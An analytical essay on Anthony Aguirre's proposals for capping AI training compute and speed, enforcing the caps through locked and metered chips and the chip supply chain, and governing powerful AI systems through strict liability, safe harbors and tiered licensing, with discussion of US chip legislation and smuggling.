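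Measurement errors also matter more under a ban. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% and lets developers choose between two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. The other multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A run that comes to 8 × 10^26 FLOP by one method could therefore come to 1.1 × 10^27 by the other, so the choice of method could determine whether the run is legal. The researchers propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, which would at least stop developers from choosing the lower one.

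### The thresholds in hardware

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write the detailed accounting rules. Developers above a reporting threshold would first send a regulator good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry a cryptographically attested record of its total FLOP and FLOP/s.

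The reporting threshold, the limit for the compute safe harbor and the cap each have a figure for total computation and one for speed:

| Rule | Total, in FLOP | Speed, in FLOP/s | H100 chips at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report | above 10^25 | above 10^18 | about 1,000 |
| Developers can claim the compute safe harbor | 10^26 at most | 10^19 at most | about 10,000 |
| Governments prohibit the system | above 10^27 | above 10^20 | about 100,000 |

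The essay puts the safe harbor "at least 10x lower" than the caps, so the figures in the middle row are upper limits. A developer within the safe harbor would face ordinary fault-based liability and would only have to supply credible estimates of its computation. The distilled student is small enough to run on a good desktop computer, but at 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP it wouldn't qualify for the safe harbor.

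In every row the total is ten million times the speed, so a cluster running at the listed speed would reach the listed total in ten million seconds, or about 116 days. A developer with 100,000 H100s could train a model up to the cap in just under four months. If the chips averaged half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its worked examples, training would take nearly eight months. The speed cap applies to a model's outputs and doesn't limit how fast a developer may train, so a developer with a million H100s at full speed could finish the same training run in 12 days.

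Aguirre chose 10^27 because it was more computation than any training run had used when he wrote, and he accepts that a higher or lower number might be justified. His reporting threshold for totals is 10^25, the same as the EU's. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, since 10^25 would also cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

The essay also equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which cost some $5 million at the time. That makes a B200 ten times as fast as an H100, but the two figures use different precisions. The H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while a B200 approaches 10^16 FLOP/s only with four- or eight-bit numbers. At 16 bits, matching 1,000 H100s would take about 440 B200s. The accounting standard would have to specify whether an operation on short numbers counts as much as one on long numbers. The Commission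 counts them equally, which under a cap would encourage developers to use longer numbers to get more out of each operation they had to report.

Keep the Future Human is also inconsistent about what the 10^27 FLOP limit covers. The main text applies it to Output Compute, the total computation behind any output, while the appendixes apply it to Training Compute. The difference doesn't matter in practice for an ordinary chat, because a thousand-token answer from the teacher would add only 2 × 10^15 FLOP. But an agent that works for weeks builds each step on the ones before, so its Output Compute keeps growing until a person makes a significant change. An agent based on the teacher would start 4 × 10^26 FLOP below the limit and, running at the speed cap, would reach it in 46 days. Only the main text's wording would therefore force regular human involvement in the largest autonomous projects.

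### One cluster with millions of users

It isn't clear how the speed cap applies to a service that many people share. Suppose the teacher answers ten million people at once, at 100 tokens a second each. Each conversation takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1/500,000 of the cap, but together they take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20 times the cap.

Aguirre defines the rate over "a series of outputs". One user's answers seem to form their own series, which would make the service legal. But he also says that for steady inference the rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster, which would make the service illegal if it ran on one cluster. In the main text, he applies the limit to an AI system of connected neural networks and other software. This suggests that conversations count together only if the copies of the model exchange information.

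Counting copies together only when they are connected suits the purpose of the cap best, since a million copies working on the same project might amount to one very fast agent in a way that ten million unrelated chats don't. It is also the hardest version to enforce, because developers can connect copies through software in minutes, and a meter on a chip records how much the chip computes but not whether the results end up in one project.

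Counting by cluster is easier to verify, but a popular service would reach the limit without doing anything dangerous. The company could split the service among 20 separate clusters of 100,000 H100s each and still serve the same number of people. The cap would then affect how the company arranged its data centres more than how much AI it provided.

At the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, the teacher could produce 50 million tokens a second, about as much as ten million people can read in that time. The cap would limit what one system can do, but it wouldn't slow the system to a pace that human overseers could follow without relying on other machines.

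### From a US pause to an international limit

Keep the Future Human gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps, beginning with the United States. On national security grounds, the executive branch would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would go to companies that are based in the US, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Read literally, the chip condition would add little, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the vast majority of advanced AI chips. Aguirre may have meant chips that American companies design. The US would press other countries to take similar steps and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused.

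Within about a year, developers operating in the US would have to register every training run above 10^25 FLOP in a government database. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a weaker version of this rule, starting at 10^26 FLOP. Chipmakers would have to build in controls so that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needed regular permission from a remote governor to keep running. The same database would record the total computation done on that hardware.

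The US, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each member would impose hardware rules at least as strict as the American ones, and reports on computation would go to the agency as well as to national authorities. Members would use export controls to keep high-end chips from countries that stayed out and offer technical help to those that joined. A treaty among chipmaking countries makes little sense without Taiwan, but China claims the island and objects to its joining treaties as a state.

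There has been some political movement towards international limits. In September 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). By November, the EU was looking towards a global AI deal after the US midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which FLI publishes. The plan depends far more on the US and China, but Europe has some leverage because ASML, the only company that makes the machines for etching these chips, is Dutch.

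In the last stage, chips would report their use directly to the international agency. The agency and the member states would agree on limits, which each country would make law. They could lower the limits to offset better algorithms, or raise them if developers could show that larger systems were safe, for instance with mathematical proofs. Aguirre doesn't specify a voting rule. If changes required unanimity, one country could block an unwise increase, but also a reduction needed because algorithms had improved.

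Lowering the cap would also affect existing models. Aguirre's licensing scheme prohibits deploying systems above the cap as well as training them, so without an exemption, some models that were within the limit when developers trained them would become illegal to run.

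## Enforcing limits through chips and their supply chain

A developer could ignore these accounting rules and report a false total. Aguirre therefore wants the chips to supply much of the evidence, and to stop working when the developer reaches the limit. In Keep the Future Human he argues that governments can control hardware far more easily than software. Anyone can copy a program for almost nothing, alter it in seconds and send it across a border, whereas an AI chip is a physical object that costs $30,000 to $50,000, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them.

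### A short supply chain

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a small number of companies. ASML makes the machines that print the chips, TSMC manufactures most of them, and a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. A rule that binds these companies would cover almost every new AI chip, so governments wouldn't have to watch everyone who writes AI software.

Aguirre compares computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Chips have an advantage over uranium because their makers can build locks into them. Apple can remotely disable a stolen iPhone, and Intel and IBM sell server processors with features that they unlock remotely once the customer pays.

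The companies in this chain answer to different governments, though, and each has sales to lose. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in December 2026, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the bill gives partner countries 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators had already replaced an outright ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

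### Keys, signatures and licences

The controls Aguirre proposes rely on public-key cryptography. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, in each chip, where no software on the chip can read it out. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that this chip signed a message and that nobody has altered it since. Each request includes a new random number, which the chip also signs, so that a cheat cannot reuse an old reply.

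A chip needs signed permission from a "governor" to keep computing. By default, Aguirre expects the governor to be the company that sold the chip. The governor keeps a private key, and every chip stores the matching public key. If the governor signs a licence for one H100 to perform 10^20 more operations, the chip checks the signature, adds that amount to its allowance, and stops when the allowance runs out. At full speed, 10^20 operations take about 28 hours. The chip must have a counter that its owner can't reset. A licence is a short file that someone could carry into the building, so the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection.

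### Five controls and the limits they would enforce

Aguirre lists five things such chips could do for a governor. The first is **geolocation**. The chip responds to signed queries from stations at known locations, which lets the governor work out roughly where the chip is. This shows which country's law applies and which chips have gone missing, though it doesn't directly enforce either cap.

With **allow-listed connections**, each chip exchanges data only with other chips on a list it holds. The governor then knows how large a cluster can get, and can keep it below the about 100,000 H100s that correspond to the speed cap. Small clusters also make very large training runs slow. A group of 1,000 H100s would need more than 30 years to reach the cap on total computation, unless developers learned to train one model across many such groups over slower links.

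**Metered computing**, the licence scheme above, supports the cap on total computation by showing the governor how much each chip has computed. A cluster running at the speed cap uses just under 1% of the total cap in a day, so a governor that issued daily licences could stop a run very close to the limit. It could also switch off a dangerous model by refusing the next licence. But the meter doesn't show whether the operations went into one huge model, a hundred small ones or a weather forecast.

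A **speed limit** keeps a model below a set number of operations per second. The governor could impose it with a short allow-list or by throttling each chip. The governor would learn the model's maximum speed, but not how much anyone used the model.

**Attested training** records information that the meter doesn't. During training, the chips sign a record of the program, the data, the amount of computation and the resulting weights. Instead of the data and weights themselves, the record can hold a "hash" of each, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A regulator could then check that a model came from a particular run of, say, 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A distilled model's record would also have to refer to its teacher's record, but text from the open web comes with no such record.

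### Locating a chip by the speed of light

To locate a chip, a station sends it a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, and this one has to go there and back. If the reply takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, then

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip at most 1,500 km from the station. (Aguirre gives the limit as c × t, which is correct but twice as loose as necessary.) Such a reply to a station in Singapore would rule out the chip being in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Ruling out the mainland is harder from Taiwan because the strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a station on the island would need a reply within roughly a millisecond.

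The owner of a chip can make it look farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer. Forwarding the question to a smuggled chip elsewhere only adds delay. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's private key and put a copy near the station.

In practice the estimate is much rougher than the formula suggests. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and network equipment adds delays, so a signal takes at least 10 milliseconds to reach a chip 1,000 km away and return. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

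A chip that never responds may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or unplugged. The governor can act on the lack of response only if the chip needs permission to keep running.

### What exists in late 2026

When Aguirre wrote the essay, the case for these controls rested on reports from the research group GovAI and the think tanks CNAS and RAND. The CNAS and RAND reports were mainly about whether the US could use such features to enforce export controls. Aguirre proposes using the same features to enforce a limit on everyone, including Americans.

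The most ambitious design since then is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed it for ARIA, a British government research funder, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It adds a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the chip and blocks anything that breaks the agreed rules. The design is "flexible" because the rules are software, so governments could agree on new ones without replacing the chips. A second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), compares building the parts into new chips, retrofitting them to old ones, and changing only firmware or software.

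Nobody has deployed a flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the modules conceptual and recommends that governments pursue two simpler measures in parallel: offline licences, and fixed sets of chips that can connect only with each other. These correspond to Aguirre's metering and allow-lists.

Location checks are much further along. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for chip tracking, points to working prototypes on H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia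 announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US, but it didn't give a start date.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as a single cluster at Aguirre's speed cap would contain. Customers run the software to show American auditors where their chips are, so a company with something to hide has an incentive to leave it off some of its machines.

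The other four functions exist only in parts or on paper:

| Function | Available by December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geolocation | Nvidia's tool; prototypes on H100s | A version that works against an unwilling owner |
| Allow-listed connections | Designs in research reports | Network hardware that refuses unlisted chips |
| Metered computing | Pay-to-unlock features on ordinary server processors | A protected counter and licence check on AI chips |
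| Speed limit | Speed settings that the owner controls | Settings that the owner can't change |
| Attested training | H100s can sign a report of the firmware they run | A signed record of a whole training run |

In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre says he thinks the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of the system. He expects software and firmware updates to meet many of the requirements, but says a robust, lasting system would need changes to later generations of chips. An update can add a counter or a licence check to an H100, but not an enclosure to protect them from someone with the tools and time to tamper with the chip.

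### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill aims to keep advanced chips out of China. It would have the Commerce Department require every advanced AI chip exported from the US to have a mechanism for detecting whether it has been diverted.

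The mechanism could be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows periodic on-site audits as an alternative to location signals and gives the department a year to act. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections on a predictable schedule let a company move chips before the inspectors arrive. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft also excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that disable a chip without due process, and postponed throttling and telemetry until after a feasibility study.

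Even the strongest version of the act would do little to enforce Aguirre's caps, because it covers only the first of his five functions and applies only to chips abroad, while many of the largest clusters are in the United States. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, plans a bill for 2027 that would come much closer. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

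Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act in early December 2026. On December 3 Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. He also agreed to attach the MATCH Act and a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China.

In *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*, Rozen (2026) reports that much of the momentum came from a scandal involving Nvidia, which led lawmakers from both parties to demand tougher controls.

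### What Nvidia and China have said

Nvidia's public position has changed a good deal. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking, but never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, whose request for comment Nvidia did not answer. By the end of November the company required some customers to use its own tracking tool and supported congressional limits on which chips it may export. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) calls this a pivot for Huang, who had long lobbied for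 looser rules.

Nvidia has opposed remote shutdown, which Aguirre's plan requires, much more firmly. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, since hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit them. He was responding partly to the Chinese internet regulator, which a few days earlier had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and had cited the American proposals to track chips.

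China's complaint was about a control that only Americans would hold, so we can't infer from it how China would respond to one that it helped design and that also applied to American data centres. But the complaint does suggest that Chinese buyers would distrust any locked chip they couldn't inspect.

### Chips already in use

Millions of AI chips already in data centres lack these features, and a mandate for new chips would leave them as they are. How quickly they stop mattering depends on how fast the industry grows. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continues and every chip sold after some date has the new locks, then after T months the old chips' share of all computing power ever sold is

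old share = 2^(−T/9)

This share falls to a half after nine months, a tenth after two and a half years, and a hundredth after five years. Manufacturers would first need to design and test the locked chips, which usually takes two or three years for a new generation. So nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power would be under control about five years after the decision, or later if growth slowed.

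A small share can still be a lot of computation. Together, the old chips could form many clusters as large as the cap allows, so someone has to monitor them by other means until they wear out.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how governments might enforce limits through chips. The institute wants a much stricter limit than Aguirre's, prohibiting any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips there,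 and would withdraw only as reliable on-chip controls became available.

Inspections can start as soon as governments agree, without waiting for new chips. But they are more intrusive than the regime Aguirre describes, in which a few companies handle most of the enforcement and the authorities see only telemetry. His higher cap would make inspection easier, since inspectors would be looking for sites with tens of thousands of chips rather than 17.

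### Tampering and smuggling

Aguirre observes that the hardware security in phones has generally held up well. But an AI chip would have to be secure against its own owner, possibly a state with its own chip laboratories, rather than mainly against thieves, as a phone is. In October 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to read secret signing keys out of fully updated Intel server processors by tapping the connection to the memory, in an attack named TEE.fail. An owner with such a key could forge the signed reports that metering and attestation depend on.

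Tampering with a chip is harder if it sits in a sealed enclosure that erases its key when someone opens it. Each chip has its own key, so a developer who wanted to hide a run on 50,000 chips would have to open 50,000 enclosures without triggering the erasure. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If someone has tampered with 1% of the chips in a cluster, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. A flaw in the firmware would be more serious than a physical attack, because a single program that exploits it can unlock every chip of that type.

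Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms.

Chip smuggling that seriously weakens an export ban may do much less harm to a cap on very large systems. Ten thousand smuggled H100s could train many useful models, but even at full speed they would need more than three years to reach the total cap. Chips that stop working without a fresh licence would also lose most of their value to a smuggler, but a chip that only reports its location would keep its value while it stayed offline.

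Some Chinese companies have avoided smuggling chips by renting them in other countries over the internet. Geolocation can't detect this, since the chips are where they should be. That gap doesn't matter for Aguirre's purposes, because the caps limit how much a cluster computes, whoever is renting it.

### The governor's power over everyone's computing

A party that can stop any large AI cluster by withholding a signature has enormous power and learns a lot about what its customers are doing. Aguirre expects objections to both, and admits that at the national level his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He prefers it to having governments merge with the AI companies and take over the most powerful systems themselves, as some people advocate.

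To protect privacy, he proposes that the governor receive only telemetry, with no access to data or models, and that anyone be able to inspect the reporting software to confirm this. Only clusters equivalent to about 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission, so laptops and games consoles would be exempt.

This is a good answer for individuals but a weaker one for companies and armies, whose rivals could learn a lot from how much computation they use and when. Attested training would reveal even more. The threshold also covers smaller and smaller installations as chips improve. About 440 of Nvidia's B200s reach it now, and if the next three generations each improved by as much as the B200 did on the H100, about 40 chips would be enough. Unless governments raised the threshold, hospitals and universities would start to need permission.

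Aguirre suggests limiting the governor's power by splitting it. A chip could require signatures from N of M governors, so that any N can allow a computation and any M − N + 1 can block it. Suppose the governors are the United States, China and an international agency. If a chip needs all three signatures, each governor can shut down every large data centre in the world. If it needs two, the US and the agency can together switch off China's data centres, or approve an American system that China considers a threat.

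Aguirre's example treaty avoids this at first by leaving a custodian in each country to give permission for its chips to run, while the agency receives reports. A foreign power then couldn't turn off a country's chips even if that country cheated, and could respond only with diplomacy and sanctions.

Splitting the power also reduces the danger that Nvidia warned about. If there is only one governor, a thief who steals its private key can halt data centres or issue unlimited licences. Requiring three signatures out of five would force the thief to steal three keys.

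### Chips from outside the chain

The approach assumes that nobody can make large numbers of AI chips without the companies named at the start of this section. China is trying to, mainly through Huawei. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

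Having 7% of Colossus 2's computing power would leave Horinger far behind in a race to build the most powerful system, but it is much less reassuring when the aim is to enforce a cap. Epoch puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At just under two kilowatts for each Blackwell chip and its share of the server, that is enough for about 500,000 chips, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Seven per cent of that is about 80,000 H100s. On this rough estimate, Horinger could reach the limit on total training computation in about five months at full speed, or ten at half speed, without any chips from Nvidia or TSMC.

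The American supply chain therefore can't enforce the cap on China by itself. It can limit how many such sites China builds, which the MATCH Act attempts to do by restricting the machines and their servicing. But Huang has long argued that selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent and that cutting them off pushes them to develop their own technology. Chips with foreign locks would give them another reason to switch to Huawei.

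Under a treaty, China would have to impose the same requirements on Huawei as the US imposes on Nvidia. Each side would then want to take apart the other's chips to confirm that the agreed locks, and nothing else, had been added. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres. Large ones are hard to hide, especially if they use Huawei's less efficient chips, which need more power and cooling to do the same amount of computation.

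## Liability and licensing for the most dangerous systems

Aguirre relies on liability and licensing for systems below the caps, because locked chips can show how much computation a system has used but not whether it is dangerous.

### Who pays for a harm

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose AI agent, a cloud company hosts it, and a pharmacy chain deploys it to handle repeat prescriptions. The agent wrongly changes doses, injuring 200 patients, and a court sets the total damages at $10 million.

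Under fault-based liability, the usual rule in the United States, the patients must prove that a particular company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. They could easily lose against all three companies. The developer tested the agent as thoroughly as its competitors test theirs, the cloud company ran the software it received, the pharmacy followed the instructions, and nobody can explain why the agent changed the doses.

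Under strict liability, the patients only have to prove that the agent caused their injuries. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They also apply it to people who keep wild animals, so a tiger's owner is liable for the harm it does even if the cage was strong.

Joint and several liability lets the patients collect their full damages from any company held liable. Suppose the court holds the developer responsible for $6 million, the cloud company for $1 million and the pharmacy for $3 million, but the developer is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the patients get $4 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect all $10 million from either the cloud company or the pharmacy, which must then recover what it can from the other two companies.

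Aguirre wants both rules for AGI, because fault is hard to trace when many companies contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. Keep the Future Human applies them to those who create, provide or host a model, but not to "end users". The pharmacy could be covered or exempt, since it operates the agent but is also a customer.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, is narrower. It imposes strict liability only on developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, and only for catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The 200 patients would get nothing under it. The bill also exempts hosts and deployers, though they could still be liable under other laws. The institute's *Holding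 AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model.

### The terms for AGI

In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that the law treat creating and operating a system in the triple intersection as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The companies responsible would bear strict, joint and several liability for any harm the system caused. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre would hold individuals liable because lawsuits take years and tend to end in fines that large companies barely notice. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

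A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through any one of five safe harbors. The system would have to be:

- small, with computation at least ten times below the caps
- weak, meaning roughly below human experts at the tasks it is for
- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks
- passive, meaning that it can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification
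- safe, secure and controllable, according to a mathematical proof or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm

The safe harbor for small systems depends only on reported computation. The other safe harbors require a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system meets the standard. A government agency or an auditor credentialed by one would have to approve the safety case.

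Safe harbors establish in advance that strict liability does not apply to weak, narrow or passive systems. The liability rule already excludes these systems, but without a safe harbor, a court would decide after the harm whether the pharmacy agent had been narrow, and the developer might lose.

A system that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would qualify for the safe harbor for small systems even if it outperformed the top experts at everything and acted entirely on its own. The licensing scheme would still cover it, but Aguirre expects licensing to arrive later.

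Every safe harbor also shifts some risk to the victims. If an agency had approved a safety case for the pharmacy agent, the injured patients would have to prove that the company was at fault, and the company could show the court the agency's approval. The Future of Life Institute bill has no such exemption, so a developer with a very safe system benefits only because the system is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

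### Why liability comes first

Aguirre doesn't think liability is the right way to prevent large-scale risks in the long run. He wants regulators to oversee AI as they do aircraft and medicines, but he doubts they can start soon enough. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and most AI companies opposed even SB 1047, a California bill he considers quite mild. Companies are already liable for damage they cause, so a legislature could raise the standard without first writing detailed technical rules. Once regulators wrote those rules, following them would become the safe harbor.

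By September 2026, Aguirre was urging every country to introduce both licensing and liability immediately (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). He also called for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, without mentioning the condition of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The statement is short, so he may not have meant to drop that condition.

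### The five tiers

The licensing scheme in Keep the Future Human sorts systems into tiers by how many of the three properties they have. Aguirre's tests for each property imply a tier for most of his examples, though he doesn't assign them himself.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing | Siri |
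| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use | GPT-4, AlphaFold |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that puts the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits | o3, MuZero |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the same, plus cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, alignment with human values, and resistance to misuse | None given |
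| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | None given |

The audits in RT-2 include red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, both as ordinary users and with access to its inner workings.

Some systems are hard to classify. A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow, which puts it in RT-1, but one that drives as well as an expert would also count as intelligent and move to RT-2. Aguirre describes MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, as general and intelligent. If playing a whole game unaided counts as a many-step task, MuZero is also autonomous and would need a kill switch. Regulators could avoid this by counting only tasks that matter in the real world. o3 moves up to RT-3 if someone could easily turn it into an agent, and many systems of 2026 might also meet that test.

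Aguirre would put some systems in a higher tier because of their use. An expert virology system, for example, could help someone make a biological weapon even if it were narrow and passive.

The plan bans only what exceeds a cap. A system trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP that matched the top experts in every field would be legal if regulators approved the developer's plan before training and its safety case before deployment. A model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP would be illegal even if it performed poorly and was harmless, and no safety case could change that until countries agreed to lift the cap.

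For now, the requirements for RT-3 might have much the same effect as a ban, because they include alignment with human values, which Aguirre thinks no known method can achieve. But a regulator can accept a weak safety case, especially if a rival country is about to build AGI. Aguirre also lets governments set the authorised level of risk, so a permissive government could approve a system that a cautious one would reject.

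Regulators would also have to choose a tier before training, when nobody knows exactly what the system will be able to do. Although a developer can calculate a training run's computation in advance, it could register a system for RT-2 and find after training that the system is AGI, which someone could then steal or use in secret.

### Damages a company can't pay

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars of harm. Even under strict liability, the company can't lose more than it is worth:

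expected harm = 1% × $1,000 billion = $10 billion

expected cost to the company = 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the project would otherwise earn $3 billion, then on average the company gains $2 billion by going ahead, while society as a whole loses $7 billion. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof".

The company also has too little reason to invest in safety. Halving the chance of disaster would save society $5 billion on average but the company only $500 million. A measure that left the chance at 1% but limited the harm to $200 billion would save society $8 billion and the company nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way. A smaller company worth $1 billion would have even less reason to invest, because its expected cost from the same project would be only $10 million. Nobody would be left to sue if the disaster caused human extinction.

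Personal criminal liability helps because an executive can't escape prison through bankruptcy. But under Aguirre's scheme it would require at least gross negligence, and an executive who followed normal industry practice probably wouldn't meet that standard.

Making hosts jointly liable would help more. A cloud company worth $2 trillion could pay the other $900 billion, so its expected cost would be $9 billion, and it would have a strong reason to check what it was hosting. The Future of Life Institute bill exempts hosts, which protects companies that have little control over the model but removes this source of money and this reason to check.

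### Ways to close the gap

Governments could require developers to buy insurance. An insurer that covered the whole trillion dollars and judged the risk correctly would charge at least $10 billion, so the developer would face the full expected cost before starting. But a trillion dollars is more than the entire reinsurance industry's capital, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate the risk from. Insurance would work better for harms of a few billion dollars.

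An article in Lawfare proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay, much as American insurers cover a failed competitor's claims through state funds. Ten companies worth $100 billion each could together just cover $1 trillion in damages. A company running a risky project would still lose at most $100 billion, but the other nine would have good reason to watch it and to demand common safety standards. This arrangement could also give established companies a say over new competitors.

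Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, after near misses. If an AI system does a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for the risk it took. In the example, the company's expected cost is $9 billion too low. If the project had a 20% chance of a near miss, damages of $45 billion for that event would make up the difference:

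20% × $45 billion = $9 billion

The company could pay $45 billion. But if the chance of a near miss were 5%, the damages would have to be $180 billion, which it couldn't pay. For this company, the method works fully only if the chance of a near miss is at least 9%, so it fails for disasters that come without warning. The method would also require a change in American law, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has suggested that they should rarely exceed nine times the victim's loss. A court would also have to estimate how close a small accident came to being a catastrophe.

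Licensing doesn't depend on what the company can pay. A regulator that allowed at most a one-in-10,000 chance of such a harm would refuse a riskier project whether the developer was worth a billion dollars or a trillion. But the regulator would need a credible estimate of the risk, which is as hard for it to make as for an insurer.

### Innovation, incumbents and open models

Strict liability can also deter projects that would do more good than harm, because a developer would pay for all the harm its system did but receive only part of the benefit. Most of the value of a new cure, for example, goes to patients. Aguirre answers in Keep the Future Human that good regulation changes the direction of innovation rather than the amount, and the safe harbors are supposed to direct it towards tools. Redirecting innovation doesn't help if a particular benefit requires AGI.

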